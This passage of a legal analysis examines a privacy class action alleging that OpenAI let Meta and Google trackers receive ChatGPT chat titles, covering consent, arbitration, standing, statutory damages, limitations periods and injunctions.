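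The trial judge ruled for Google, reasoning that the general policy covered the collection, which happened in other browsers too. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the judge should have asked what a reasonable user, who isn't a lawyer, would have understood from all of Google's statements, including the Chrome notice. It also held that users must have consented to the particular conduct at issue or to substantially the same conduct. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that a judge largely refused in June 2026 to dismiss the users' individual claims in what appears to be the same litigation.

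OpenAI bases its consent argument on two passages in its privacy policy. It defines personal data to include prompts in one, and says in the other that it may disclose personal data to vendors and service providers. A careful reader can connect the two, and some judges would expect users to do so. But those judges would still need to decide whether Meta and Google are the kind of companies OpenAI described.

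OpenAI has a good argument that its policy covered Google if Google used chat titles only in its reports to OpenAI on visits to ChatGPT.com. A company that does only this is a vendor in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI named web analytics services as an example of a vendor.

If the company also adds the titles to its own profiles of users and sells advertising based on them, it is no longer acting only for OpenAI. A user who had read the 2025 policy closely would have concluded that OpenAI did not allow this. If Meta and Google did this, as Couture alleges, the phrase "vendors and service providers" doesn't cover what they did.

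The consent defense depends on many of the same facts as the argument that Meta and Google were only tools of OpenAI. Evidence that they used the titles for their own purposes would seriously weaken both defenses.

OpenAI's position is weaker for Meta than for Google. The vendors it listed in 2025 included hosting companies and payment processors but no advertising companies or social networks. OpenAI lists "social networks and large advertising platforms" among its marketing partners on a help page about promoting its products elsewhere. Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, which reposts a *WIRED* article, gives the example of an OpenAI ad on Instagram, which Meta owns. Couture can argue that OpenAI never used "service provider" to include companies like Meta. OpenAI might try to keep the April change out of evidence, because federal rules limit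 the use of later precautions to prove earlier wrongdoing. Couture could still offer it only to show what OpenAI meant by "service provider".

The newer policy does not clearly cover chat titles either. On the help page, OpenAI says it gives marketing partners identifiers, such as a hashed email address, and basic information, such as whether someone visited a page about one of its products. It adds, "We do not share your conversations with these marketing partners." A spokesperson told Adweek something similar, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI updates U.S. privacy policy to formalize data-sharing with advertisers* (2026). A table in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) of September 10 lists vendors, service providers and affiliates as possible recipients of prompts, but not marketing partners.

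OpenAI can reconcile these statements with its motion by explaining that prompts may go to companies that help run ChatGPT, such as cloud providers, but not to companies that advertise it. But this explanation doesn't help OpenAI with Meta, because it confirms that a reasonable user would not have expected a marketing partner to learn the topic of a chat. OpenAI would have to rely on the distinction between a chat's title and the chat itself.

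A user can also consent to one use of a message without consenting to another. In the *Gmail Litigation* (2013), Judge Lucy Koh held that people who had agreed to let Google screen email for objectionable content had not agreed to let it scan their messages for advertising. Similarly, OpenAI's policy allows vendors to handle prompts for OpenAI's benefit, but that doesn't establish that users agreed to let those vendors use the prompts for other customers.

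### Health, money and OpenAI's marketing

In her amended complaint, Couture replies that OpenAI encouraged users to confide in ChatGPT, citing the "healthcare ally" report from January and the June report about money questions. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI responds that its policies tell users that prompts on any subject may go to vendors and service providers, with no exception for health or budgeting.

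OpenAI reads the text correctly. If a policy covers all prompts, it covers a question about chest pain, and an advertisement that encourages such questions does not amend the policy.

The marketing may still affect how a reasonable user would read the policy. Under *Calhoun*, a judge has to consider a company's other statements along with its policy. Calling ChatGPT a healthcare ally is weaker evidence than Google's notice about Chrome, because it is a claim about usefulness rather than a promise about where data would go. The June report also appears to date from after Couture sued, so it could not have influenced what she typed before then, though it might help show that OpenAI knew how personal many chats were.

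OpenAI's statements about advertisers would help Couture more. When it announced plans for ads in January 2026, OpenAI said it would keep conversations "private from advertisers", according to PPC Land. OpenAI can answer that it meant companies that buy ads in ChatGPT, while Meta and Google were selling ads for ChatGPT. Few users would have thought about that difference. The statement cannot help her with chats from 2025, though, because OpenAI had not yet made it.

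### Consent through Facebook and Google

Citing Facebook's and Google's terms, OpenAI argues that if Couture gave Meta permission to collect data from the websites she visits, Meta had her consent when it collected a chat title, and OpenAI did not help Meta do anything unlawful. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed the line at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage.

The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Smith v. Facebook* (2018). Facebook users had sued over data the company collected when they visited cancer organizations' websites and other health sites. The court upheld the dismissal because Facebook had disclosed that it collected information from other websites, and the users had agreed to its terms. The decision is unpublished, but it is probably OpenAI's best precedent on consent.

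Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California declined to follow it in the *Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation* (2022), which concerned hospitals' patient portals. He thought a reasonable user would not have understood from Meta's general disclosures that it would receive information about people's dealings with their doctors. Meta had also told users that it required its partners to have the lawful right to share users' data. If OpenAI had no such right, a Facebook user could fairly say she had not agreed to this sharing.

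A chat on ChatGPT.com falls between these cases. The site is open to the public, like the ones in *Smith*, but each conversation belongs to one user, like a page in a patient portal. A chat title can show what a user wrote about herself, while the address of an article about cancer shows only what someone chose to read. Orrick's reasoning therefore seems to fit chats better, at least when they are about personal problems.

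*Calhoun* makes it harder for Google to argue that users consented, but does not rule that argument out. Google's general disclosure was not enough by itself to win that case because Google had made a more specific promise about Chrome. Couture would need a comparable statement, and OpenAI's denials that it shares conversations with marketing partners may qualify. However, because those statements came from OpenAI rather than Google, a judge might find that they don't limit what users had agreed to let Google collect.

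The consent defense is strongest against the users whom Meta and Google could most easily identify. Couture relies on her Facebook and Google accounts to show that the companies could connect chat titles to her, but OpenAI can cite the same accounts to argue that she accepted the companies' terms.

### Whether consent came first

The Ninth Circuit held in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022) that Section 631 requires a person's consent before an interception. Florentino Javier answered questions on a website to get an insurance quote while software recorded what he entered. At the end, he clicked a button with a notice that clicking it meant accepting the site's privacy policy. The judges predicted that the California Supreme Court would not treat that click as valid consent to the earlier recording.

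OpenAI has a better argument about the timing of consent. A user who sees the notice can read it before sending a message, and no chat title exists until OpenAI has received that message. This delay also weakens Couture's claim that anyone read her prompts in transit.

Users can consent only to what a company has already told them. A person who asked ChatGPT about divorce in October 2025 could not have agreed to wording that OpenAI published the following April. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* describes an April 30, 2026 email about the new practices. OpenAI can use that email to argue that people who kept using ChatGPT accepted the change, but not to excuse the April 28 disclosures.

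Bekos and colleagues still saw chat titles going to Meta for some weeks in May. For chats from those weeks, OpenAI can rely on both the new policy and the email, so the argument that "limited information" doesn't include chat titles would matter more than the timing.

### People without accounts and people who refused cookies

People who use ChatGPT without an account never go through a sign-up screen, so OpenAI cannot argue that they accepted its policy there. OpenAI has to rely instead on the homepage notice or on their use of the service.

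Logged-out users may have less to complain about, since IMDEA saw titles go to Google only from logged-in users. If that was true throughout the period, the weakness in OpenAI's consent defense for logged-out users might never matter for disclosures to Google. IMDEA's tests do not show what Meta received about logged-out users.

Cookie choices could help either side. OpenAI says in its *Cookie policy* that whether people can choose which cookies it uses depends on the law where they are. It also lists cookies that record visitors' choices about analytics and marketing. If OpenAI kept those records, it could show that a particular user had accepted marketing cookies. But a user who lets a website measure its advertising has not necessarily agreed to reveal what she asked a chatbot.

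A user who refused cookies but whose titles still went to Google, as happened in IMDEA's tests, has a much stronger case. That user could argue that OpenAI asked for permission, was refused and sent the data anyway. The same argument would help users who had turned on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data, if OpenAI sent their titles to Meta after promising to honor the setting.

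Most users probably never made a choice about the marketing setting. According to Askhoma, *WIRED* found that the setting was on by default in the two free accounts it checked and off in the two paid ones. Leaving a default alone is weak evidence of agreement, especially if the user didn't know the setting existed. A user who found it and read OpenAI's explanation would have been told that the company did not share conversations.

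### Deciding consent before discovery

Huff may be able to read OpenAI's policies at this stage, but proof that a company published a policy on a certain date doesn't prove that a particular user had notice of it. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen* (2018) against using documents from outside a complaint to settle factual disputes before discovery. The date Couture opened her account and the screens she saw are facts of that kind, unless her amended complaint concedes them.

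Courts can more easily decide early what the policies mean. *Smith* shows that a court can dismiss a case when the disclosure is clear enough. But if the text can reasonably be read in two ways, the judge should let the case continue. Chhabria applied that rule in the *Facebook Consumer Privacy User Profile Litigation* (2019), which arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. For each challenged practice, he asked whether users could plausibly have read Facebook's terms as not disclosing it, and he found consent to some practices but not to others.

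Under that approach, OpenAI should find it hard to win on its own policy. It told users in 2025 that vendors would handle their data only on its instructions, and Couture alleges that Meta and Google went beyond those instructions. A judge would need to reject a reasonable reading of the policy or find those allegations implausible to dismiss the case on this ground. The argument from Facebook's and Google's terms has a better chance at this stage because the court dismissed *Smith* at an early stage.

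### Arbitration and the ban on class actions

If Couture accepted OpenAI's terms, she also accepted its rules for disputes, unless she opted out. OpenAI requires users to take claims to a private arbitrator individually and bars them from joining class actions. The requirement covers claims that arose before the terms existed. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, or within 30 days after a change to the arbitration rules takes effect. The first of these periods has no start date for someone who has always used ChatGPT without an account.

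Before starting a case, the user and the company must try to settle the dispute informally. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* provides a form for this and gives them 60 days. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked these rules against Couture. News reports on its two motions to dismiss don't mention arbitration, and searches up to December 6, 2026 found no request for it. The reason isn't public. Couture may have opted out, or OpenAI may prefer to seek a ruling that would discourage similar suits rather than face thousands of separate arbitrations. It may also have worried that asking for arbitration would subject its homepage notice to the strict test from *Chabolla*, which could weaken its consent defense.

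OpenAI may be losing its right to compel arbitration. In *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a party can waive its right to arbitrate through its conduct in a lawsuit, even if the delay doesn't harm the other side. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *Newirth v. Aegis Senior Communities* (2019) that asking a court to dismiss claims on their merits is inconsistent with wanting to arbitrate them, and OpenAI has now asked for such a dismissal twice. It could still argue that other members of the proposed class must arbitrate, since they are not yet parties to the case. But in *Hill v. Xerox Business Services* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found that a company had waived its right against absent class members too, based on its conduct before the judge certified the class.

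Couture sued OpenAI Global, LLC, but the terms are an agreement with OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The terms expressly extend the limits on OpenAI's liability to its affiliates but don't do the same for the arbitration rules. Couture could therefore argue that OpenAI Global can't enforce those rules, though courts sometimes allow a closely related company to do so. Microsoft, which is less closely related to OpenAI, failed in September 2026 to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

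Even without arbitration, OpenAI might rely on the ban on class actions when Couture asks Huff to certify a class. But under the company's terms, if a court strikes down part of the dispute rules in a way that would allow a class action, all of those rules become unenforceable, including the requirement to arbitrate.

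## Whether the plaintiff has an injury a federal court can hear

Huff can't rule on consent or any other part of the merits unless Couture has standing. Couture must show a concrete injury that OpenAI caused and that a court can remedy. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words to exclude suits over lawbreaking that hasn't harmed the plaintiff.

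News reports on OpenAI's motions don't mention standing, but Huff has to consider it because the parties can't waive it. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit's leading case on standing and web tracking, the trial judge dismissed the claims against Microsoft for lack of standing even though only its co-defendant had raised the issue.

### Why a right to sue is not enough

California's Section 637.2 doesn't require actual damages, as Bursor & Fisher point out in the original complaint. But the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have a concrete injury, and no legislature can waive that requirement. The Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that it applies even if the defendant violated a statute that lets the plaintiff sue.

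The current test comes from *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had added notices to people's credit reports that wrongly suggested they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the people whose reports were sent to other businesses had standing because their injury was close to defamation, a harm courts have long recognized. It held that the others had no standing because nobody outside TransUnion had seen the notices in their files.

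Under *TransUnion*, a plaintiff's injury must have a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized, but the match doesn't have to be exact. The Court found the harm from TransUnion's misleading notices close enough to defamation, which requires a literally false statement. It also named disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion as examples of traditional harms, which gives Couture two obvious comparisons.

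### The pet store visitor

Ashley Popa looked at pet supplies on a store's website. The site used Microsoft Clarity, a recording tool that captured her mouse movements and clicks, the products she viewed, and part of her address, but not the street number or zip code. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap statute.

In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2025) compared Popa's injury with the two privacy torts named in *TransUnion*, both of which require something "highly offensive" to a reasonable person. A standard example of intrusion is a neighbor who photographs someone's bedroom through a telescopic lens for two weeks. Rakoff thought Microsoft's Clarity software was more like a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. Popa lost because she had identified nothing embarrassing or private in the data.

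She had also argued, citing the *Internet Tracking Litigation*, that any violation of a privacy statute is an injury. Rakoff answered that there was "no free-roaming privacy right at common law", only four separate privacy torts. He didn't overrule the earlier case, in which Facebook had allegedly compiled a "cradle-to-grave profile" of people's browsing, and he acknowledged that tracking software could be offensive if it captured "sensitive medical or financial information". Unlike many rulings on web tracking, *Popa* is a published decision, so it binds Huff.

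The Ninth Circuit later stood by the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. Popa's lawyers had argued that Americans have long had a right to keep their affairs, sensitive or not, from "prying eyes". Jim Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, describes the court as slightly more restrictive than some other appeals courts.

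Her lawyers' argument fits Couture's case better than Popa's. Tapping a telephone is a standard example of intrusion, whatever the callers are discussing. The comparison with a store clerk works for clicks on dog food but not very well for a conversation. Couture can also cite *Jones v. Ford Motor Co.* (2023), in which cars had allegedly copied drivers' text messages and call logs. The Ninth Circuit found standing there, apparently without considering what the messages were about. Rakoff read *Jones* narrowly but left it in place. Couture's difficulty is that Ford's cars allegedly copied whole messages, while her lawyers' recordings show only titles.

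The tort of public disclosure is a weaker comparison for the plaintiff because it requires publicity, and telling Meta and Google about a chat is not the same as telling the public. Some appeals courts require a plaintiff's injury to match each element of the common-law tort, while others ask only whether it is the same kind of harm. Rakoff did not choose between these approaches. Intrusion is the safer comparison because it doesn't require publicity.

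### How judges have applied *Popa*

In *Khamooshi v. Politico LLC* (2025), a case in the Northern District of California, four people sued the news company Politico over trackers on its website. They listed the kinds of data involved, including IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), device types, location and "browsing activity". Judge Sallie Kim held that plaintiffs must identify the specific information a company disclosed. Some browsing is private and some isn't, so she couldn't tell from the term "browsing activity" whether the information was private. The plaintiffs also argued that their data had a market value, but they hadn't lost any chance to sell it.

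*Torres v. SeatGeek*, which is unrelated to the *Torres* case against Prudential, is a little closer to Couture's. Jose Torres visited a ticket website whose trackers allegedly sent data to three companies. Each company matched the data to a profile it already had of him, and he later saw targeted advertisements. Judge Laurel Beeler called his allegations "more robust than those in *Popa*" but dismissed the case in May 2026. Torres hadn't created an account, bought anything or typed a search, so the companies had received only technical data about a visit to a public website, and adding that data to their profiles of him didn't make it private.

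Lawrence Burns, who represents companies, is too confident when he concludes in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High* (2026) that even a detailed tracking claim will fail without sensitive data or deceptive conduct. According to the National Law Review, Judge Illston distinguished *Popa* in *Krzyzek v. OpenX* because OpenX had allegedly followed people across many websites and built detailed profiles of them. Couture's complaint concerns a single website, but a year of ChatGPT chat titles could reveal more about a person than their visits to a hundred online shops.

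The ruling that should worry Couture most is *Maghoney v. Dotdash Meredith* (February 2026), from her own district. A man alleged that the website Verywell Health had passed his searches about genital warts and treatment for sexually transmitted infections to advertisers. The judge dismissed the case because nothing in the search terms showed that they "were tied to his personal medical history", according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026). The judge also rejected his claim of anxiety as conclusory and his fear of identity theft as speculative.

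*Maghoney* seems too strict. An advertiser that learns someone looked up a disease will probably conclude that the person has it, even though people also look up diseases they don't have. Many people would find that highly offensive. The case is also weaker than Couture's in one respect, because the searches were linked to an IP address, while Couture alleges a link to a Facebook ID. People often describe their own circumstances to a chatbot, so a chat is more likely than a search to show whose illness it concerns, though the chat's title may omit that detail.

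### The Gemini and motor vehicle department cases

Two other 2026 dismissals show how a lack of specific sensitive data can defeat a case at different stages.

The Gemini suit, *Thele v. Google*, failed at an early stage. Two users accused Google of tracking their private messages. Their complaint said the messages could reveal medical, financial and religious information, among other things, but the National Law Review notes that it did not identify particular messages. Judge Noel Wise ruled on July 7 that the users had not shown that Gemini harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Vivian Wen, a lawyer at Covington, quotes the central problem, which was that the users did not identify "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used".

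The suit over the California Department of Motor Vehicles' website lasted much longer. In January 2023, Mikhail Gershzon alleged that the Meta Pixel on the site had sent Meta people's names, email addresses and disability information. Those allegations were specific, and the judge let the case proceed in *Gershzon v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). By February 2026, Meta was arguing that it had never received either plaintiff's disability status and that the rest of their browsing was not embarrassing or private (MLex, *Meta opposes class certification in Calif. DMV Pixel-tracking case*, 2026). A judge later threw out the case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta got any personal or embarrassing information (Law360, *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*).

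The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a case about the Pixel on tax-filing websites, in which the court emphasized that plaintiffs must eventually prove standing, not just allege it.

Couture has better evidence than Thele of what the technology does, because her lawyers recorded chat titles going to Meta and Google. But the chat they recorded was a question about the Super Bowl, and the original complaint contains no evidence that either company received a title from one of Couture's own sensitive chats.

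### What Couture has said about her own chats

The original complaint alleges only that Couture entered queries "related to sensitive information about her health, finances, and other private information". Health and finances are the two subjects Rakoff singled out in *Popa*, and the complaint at least specifies that the health information was about Couture herself, a detail missing in *Maghoney*. On a motion to dismiss, Huff could reasonably infer that if the trackers routinely sent chat titles and Couture chatted about her health, they probably sent at least one title that revealed something about it.

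But Thele's complaint also listed categories, and Kim rejected categories in *Khamooshi*. OpenAI could say it doesn't know whether Couture asked about a serious illness or about how much water to drink.

Bursor & Fisher add that Meta and Google have viewed and stored Couture's data and have not destroyed it. This does little to establish an injury, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Phillips v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2023) that keeping illegally obtained records is not by itself a concrete injury.

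The standing requirement also limits how much *Flanagan* helps the plaintiff. A chat about the Super Bowl may be confidential under Section 632, but a user with only that chat would still have to explain in federal court how its disclosure resembles a highly offensive intrusion. The fact that a title counts as the contents of a message doesn't necessarily help either, because contents can be mundane.

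### What more detail would add, and what it would cost

Suppose Couture alleged that in March 2026, while logged in to Facebook, she asked ChatGPT about her own insulin doses, and that the browser tab read "Managing Insulin Doses". Huff would then know that the subject was medical, that it concerned Couture and that the title revealed the subject. She would also have reason to think Meta could connect the title to Couture's name. That allegation would be hard to dismiss under *Popa*, and one such chat would probably be enough for Couture's own standing.

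Couture objects that two companies learned what she was asking ChatGPT about. To prove the injury, she might have to disclose those topics in a public complaint, where employers and reporters who search for her name could read them.

She could still limit what the public learns about her, though it is probably too late to sue under a pseudonym. She could ask to file the details under seal, so that Huff and OpenAI could read them but the public couldn't. Judges want strong reasons for sealing part of a complaint, but medical details are among the better ones. Or she could choose a less painful example, such as a question about her mortgage, and leave out the rest.

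OpenAI presumably already has the chats unless the plaintiff deleted them, so leaving the details out of the complaint would not keep them from the company. A defendant can also challenge standing with evidence instead of relying on gaps in the complaint. OpenAI could therefore look up the titles and submit them to the court if they were bland. If they were revealing, submitting them would help prove her injury.

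Couture had a chance to add a specific query in her amended complaint, which MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reported on August 5. The coverage mentions no such query, though short news items could have left one out. The OpenAI publicity that Shopifreaks describes makes it more believable that many users have sensitive chats, but doesn't show what Couture asked. If the amended complaint adds nothing else about her, Huff could follow *Maghoney* and dismiss it, though she doesn't have to.

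The Ninth Circuit may change the test in *Drummer v. CoStar Group*, where, Burns reports, it has agreed to decide whether routinely sending someone's IP address to another company is a concrete injury under CIPA. If it is, Couture should have little trouble showing an injury, since a chat title reveals much more. A ruling for CoStar would hurt her less than a ruling against it would help her, because OpenAI would still have to explain why a chat title is no more private than an IP address.

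### Starting again in state court

If Huff finds no standing, she must dismiss the case without deciding whether anyone broke the law. She would probably let Couture amend the complaint again to add the missing details. If Couture didn't want to, or if the new details weren't enough, Couture could sue in a California court, where Article III doesn't apply.

A defendant may gain little from winning on standing, as *Khamooshi* shows. The plaintiffs sued Politico in San Francisco Superior Court in September 2024, and Politico moved the case to federal court. Politico won there a year later, but Kim sent the case back to state court. She dismissed it "with prejudice", which normally prevents a second suit, but she also held that she had no power over the claims, so the state court could still hear them.

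The case began in federal court, so Huff would have no state court to send it back to, and Couture would have to file a new case in state court. Courts generally allow one year to file CIPA claims. The California Supreme Court held in *Addison v. State of California* (1978) that a filing deadline can be paused while a timely federal suit is pending if the plaintiff then turns to state court.

OpenAI could try to move the new case to federal court, as Politico did, but it would then have to argue that Couture had a concrete injury after all. That may be one reason for OpenAI to focus on consent. A ruling that Couture agreed to the tracking would be a decision on the merits and could end her claims in both state and federal court.

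Couture would face obstacles in state court too. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a state appeals court required a concrete injury from a man suing under a federal credit reporting law. OpenAI could ask for the same rule here, though Couture would have a good response, because Section 637.2 expressly lets plaintiffs sue without showing actual damages. Burns also recommends arguing in state court that CIPA doesn't cover websites, and cites *Blaker v. NetScout Systems* (May 2026), in which a Los Angeles judge accepted that argument. But *Blaker* is much less useful to OpenAI because it concerned the provisions on pen registers, one of which refers to a "telephone line", while Couture is suing under the broader reading clause of Section 631.

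## Damages, injunctions and class treatment

Even if Couture proved an injury, she would have trouble putting a dollar value on it. Many people use ChatGPT for free, and nobody loses a measurable sum when Meta learns that they asked about foreclosure. CIPA and ECPA avoid this difficulty by setting fixed awards. Under CIPA the award grows with the number of violations, so one user's chat history could in theory support an award of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's potential liability depends on how a court would count those violations and on whether Huff lets large numbers of users sue together.

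### The two formulas

Under Section 637.2, which GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces in its current form, a person injured by a CIPA violation can sue for the greater of:

- $5,000 per violation
- three times the person's actual damages

For a single violation, tripling actual damages helps only someone who lost more than about $1,667. The legislature added the words "per violation" in 2016. Before then, the section provided simply for $5,000.

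Under 18 U.S.C. section 2520(c)(2), a judge may award the greater of:

- the plaintiff's actual damages plus any profits the violator made from the violation
- statutory damages of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is more

Damages at the daily rate exceed $10,000 only after 100 days of violations. Only OpenAI's profits would count, since it is the only defendant, and it would be hard to work out what the company earned by letting Meta see one person's chat titles. ECPA also allows reasonable lawyers' fees and, in appropriate cases, punitive damages.

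Couture's fourth count, for invasion of privacy and intrusion, carries no fixed damages amount, so a jury would have to set one. A federal jury in San Francisco did this for the same kinds of claim in *Rodriguez v. Google*, the case about data from other companies' apps. In September 2025 it awarded about $425 million to a class of roughly 98 million people, or a little over $4 each.

### One user with fifty chats

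Suppose a Californian had 50 chats on ChatGPT.com, and the tracking code sent each chat's title once to Meta and once to Google, for a total of 100 transmissions. Suppose also that every transmission broke the law and that one million class members had the same history.

The one million figure is an assumption. Bursor & Fisher's estimate of millions is for the larger class, and nobody has published the number of Californians whose titles the trackers sent.

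| What counts as one violation | CIPA, one user | CIPA, one million users | ECPA, one user | ECPA, one million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | $5,000 | $5 billion | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Each chat | $250,000 | $250 billion | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Each transmission | $500,000 | $500 billion | $10,000 | $10 billion |

The federal figures stay the same because ECPA's formula counts days. If the 50 chats took place on 50 different days, the daily rate would give $5,000, less than $10,000. The First Circuit in *Desilets v. Wal-Mart* (1999) and the Sixth Circuit in *Dorris v. Absher* (1999) held that a plaintiff gets one such sum for everything the defendant did, however many recordings it made. A judge who ignored those rulings and multiplied $10,000 by 100 transmissions would reach $1 million for one user and $1 trillion for the class.

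### What counts as one violation

How violations are counted matters much more under CIPA. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in tracking cases have counted by visitor or by session. If someone starts five chats in one sitting, there would be one violation when counting by session and five when counting by chat. Couture could also ask for one award per company, or for separate awards under Sections 631 and 632.

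The wording of Section 631 gives Couture a good argument for counting many violations. The reading clause protects "any message", so each message an outsider reads could be a separate violation, and she alleges that there were two outsiders.

OpenAI would respond by pointing to the clause on aiding wiretaps, under which Couture accuses it of aiding Meta and Google. It may have aided them only once, by installing their code. Each user could still claim a violation, since each had separate conversations, but the number of chats would not affect the number of violations.

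The California Supreme Court does not appear to have decided how to count CIPA violations. It faced a similar question in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), when the state sought penalties, capped at $2,500 per violation, from a door-to-door encyclopedia seller. The court counted the customers who had heard false statements, not the statements, because a salesman could easily tell one customer several lies in a single visit. Counting by person would fit the tracking code for much the same reason.

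The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that a restaurant chain violated the state's biometric privacy law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint. White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The next year Illinois lawmakers changed the law to allow one recovery per person.

Counting by transmission also has a strange result on a chatbot's website. If ChatGPT resent a chat's title whenever a user reopened it, as other chatbots did, and the user in the example reopened each chat nine times, there would be 1,000 transmissions and $5 million in damages, although neither company would have learned any new topic. The extra $4.5 million would depend on how the code works and how often the user reopens old chats.

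Plaintiffs' lawyers might not press for the highest possible count of violations. After winning their verdict against Meta, the Flo users asked for $5,000 per class member. A higher request would have given Meta a stronger argument that the award was unconstitutional.

### Judges' discretion and due process

Under ECPA, a court "may" assess damages. Most appeals courts that have considered the word, including the Fourth Circuit in *Nalley v. Nalley* (1995), read it to let a judge award nothing when the full sum would be unjust, but not an amount in between. Judge Huff could therefore decline to award $10,000 to someone whose only leaked title was about football.

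Section 637.2 gives a judge less discretion over damages. It also uses the word "may", but to describe the injured person's right to sue. OpenAI can argue that a judge still has some discretion over so large an award, but it would need a basis outside the statute's text.

The Constitution is a more reliable limit. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a fixed penalty violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". This test is hard to meet. The Court upheld a $75 award, more than a hundred times the 66 cents that the railroad had overcharged a passenger.

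The Ninth Circuit applied the test to a class in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). A jury had found that ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, made more than 1.8 million unlawful automated calls. At the statutory minimum of $500 a call, it owed $925 million. The appeals court held that even if $500 is a lawful penalty for one call, the total can be unconstitutional. It told the trial judge to reconsider the award, weighing factors that included its size, the company's culpability and the awards in similar cases.

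California courts have applied the idea to much smaller sums. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the owner of a mobile home park cut off a tenant's utilities. The law imposed a penalty of $100 a day with no maximum, and after 173 days the tenant won $17,300. The California Supreme Court held that the penalty was unconstitutional on the facts of the case. It objected that the penalty kept growing automatically and that the judge could not adjust it.

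An award of $500 billion would almost certainly fail under these cases. An award of $5 billion is harder to predict. Each class member would get only the $5,000 that the legislature chose, and *Williams* makes it difficult to call that sum excessive by itself. But the total would far exceed both the verdict in *Rodriguez* and the $59.5 million that the other defendants agreed to pay in the Flo case. Legal fees also reduce what users receive from that settlement. The lawyers asked for $19 million, and the judge cut their request by 5%, saying that they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets", according to Law360.

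OpenAI could not block a class action by arguing that the total damages would be too large. The Ninth Circuit held in *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010) that a judge may not refuse to certify a class because the damages would be out of proportion to the harm. OpenAI would probably have to lose at trial before a judge would reduce the award, and few companies would want to take that risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an official analysis for California lawmakers, concludes that businesses generally settle tracking suits quickly because the potential liability is so large. It quotes an estimate from the bill's sponsors that settlement demands run from $20,000 to $5 billion.

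### How far back the claims can go

Users generally have one year to sue under CIPA. Under ECPA they have two years from their first reasonable opportunity to discover the violation.

Couture sued on May 13, 2026, so her CIPA claims over chats from before May 13, 2025 are late unless something extended the deadline. Her ECPA claims are on time for all her chats from 2025 and 2026.

The Ninth Circuit held in *Bliss v. CoreCivic* (2020) that each interception starts its own deadline for suing under the federal Wiretap Act. Kathleen Bliss, a lawyer, had learned that a detention center was recording her calls with clients. She could still sue over the later recordings even if she had waited too long to sue over the first ones. Likewise, a ChatGPT user who is too late to sue over an old chat can still sue over newer ones.

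California courts sometimes start the limitations period only when a person discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Couture has a good argument for applying this rule because the browser doesn't notify the user of the second message. Anyone can see the message in the browser's developer tools, but a judge is unlikely to expect ordinary users to check there.

OpenAI's consent and statute-of-limitations defenses conflict somewhat, though not fatally. To show consent, OpenAI has to argue that its privacy policy told users what would happen to their prompts. If a judge agrees, the same policy would probably have started the limitations period, and Couture loses on either defense. If a judge finds the policy too vague for consent, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it should have alerted users to the tracking.

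A class action also protects people who haven't sued, because under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974) the federal deadline stops running for members of a proposed class while the case is pending. If Huff refused to certify the class in 2028, a user could then bring an individual ECPA claim. But under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), that user could not bring a new class action once the ordinary deadline had passed. For most people, a $10,000 claim against OpenAI would not be worth pursuing alone, with the lawyers' fees uncertain.

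### What an injunction could do

Couture also wants a court order against the practice. Section 637.2 and ECPA both allow one.

The narrowest useful order would bar OpenAI from sending chat titles to Meta or Google. OpenAI could comply by changing how the trackers handle page titles, much as Anthropic did for its analytics system. A broader order would require OpenAI to remove tracking code from every page where people chat, or to ask users' permission before loading it. Huff could also order the company to notify the users whose chat titles it had sent.

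Deleting the titles is harder because an injunction binds only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act with them, and neither Meta nor Google is a defendant. Huff could order OpenAI to ask them to delete the data, but whether OpenAI could insist would depend on its contracts. In *Brown v. Google*, by contrast, the users sued the company that held the data. In the 2024 settlement, Google agreed to destroy billions of browsing records or remove identifying details from them, and the class received no money.

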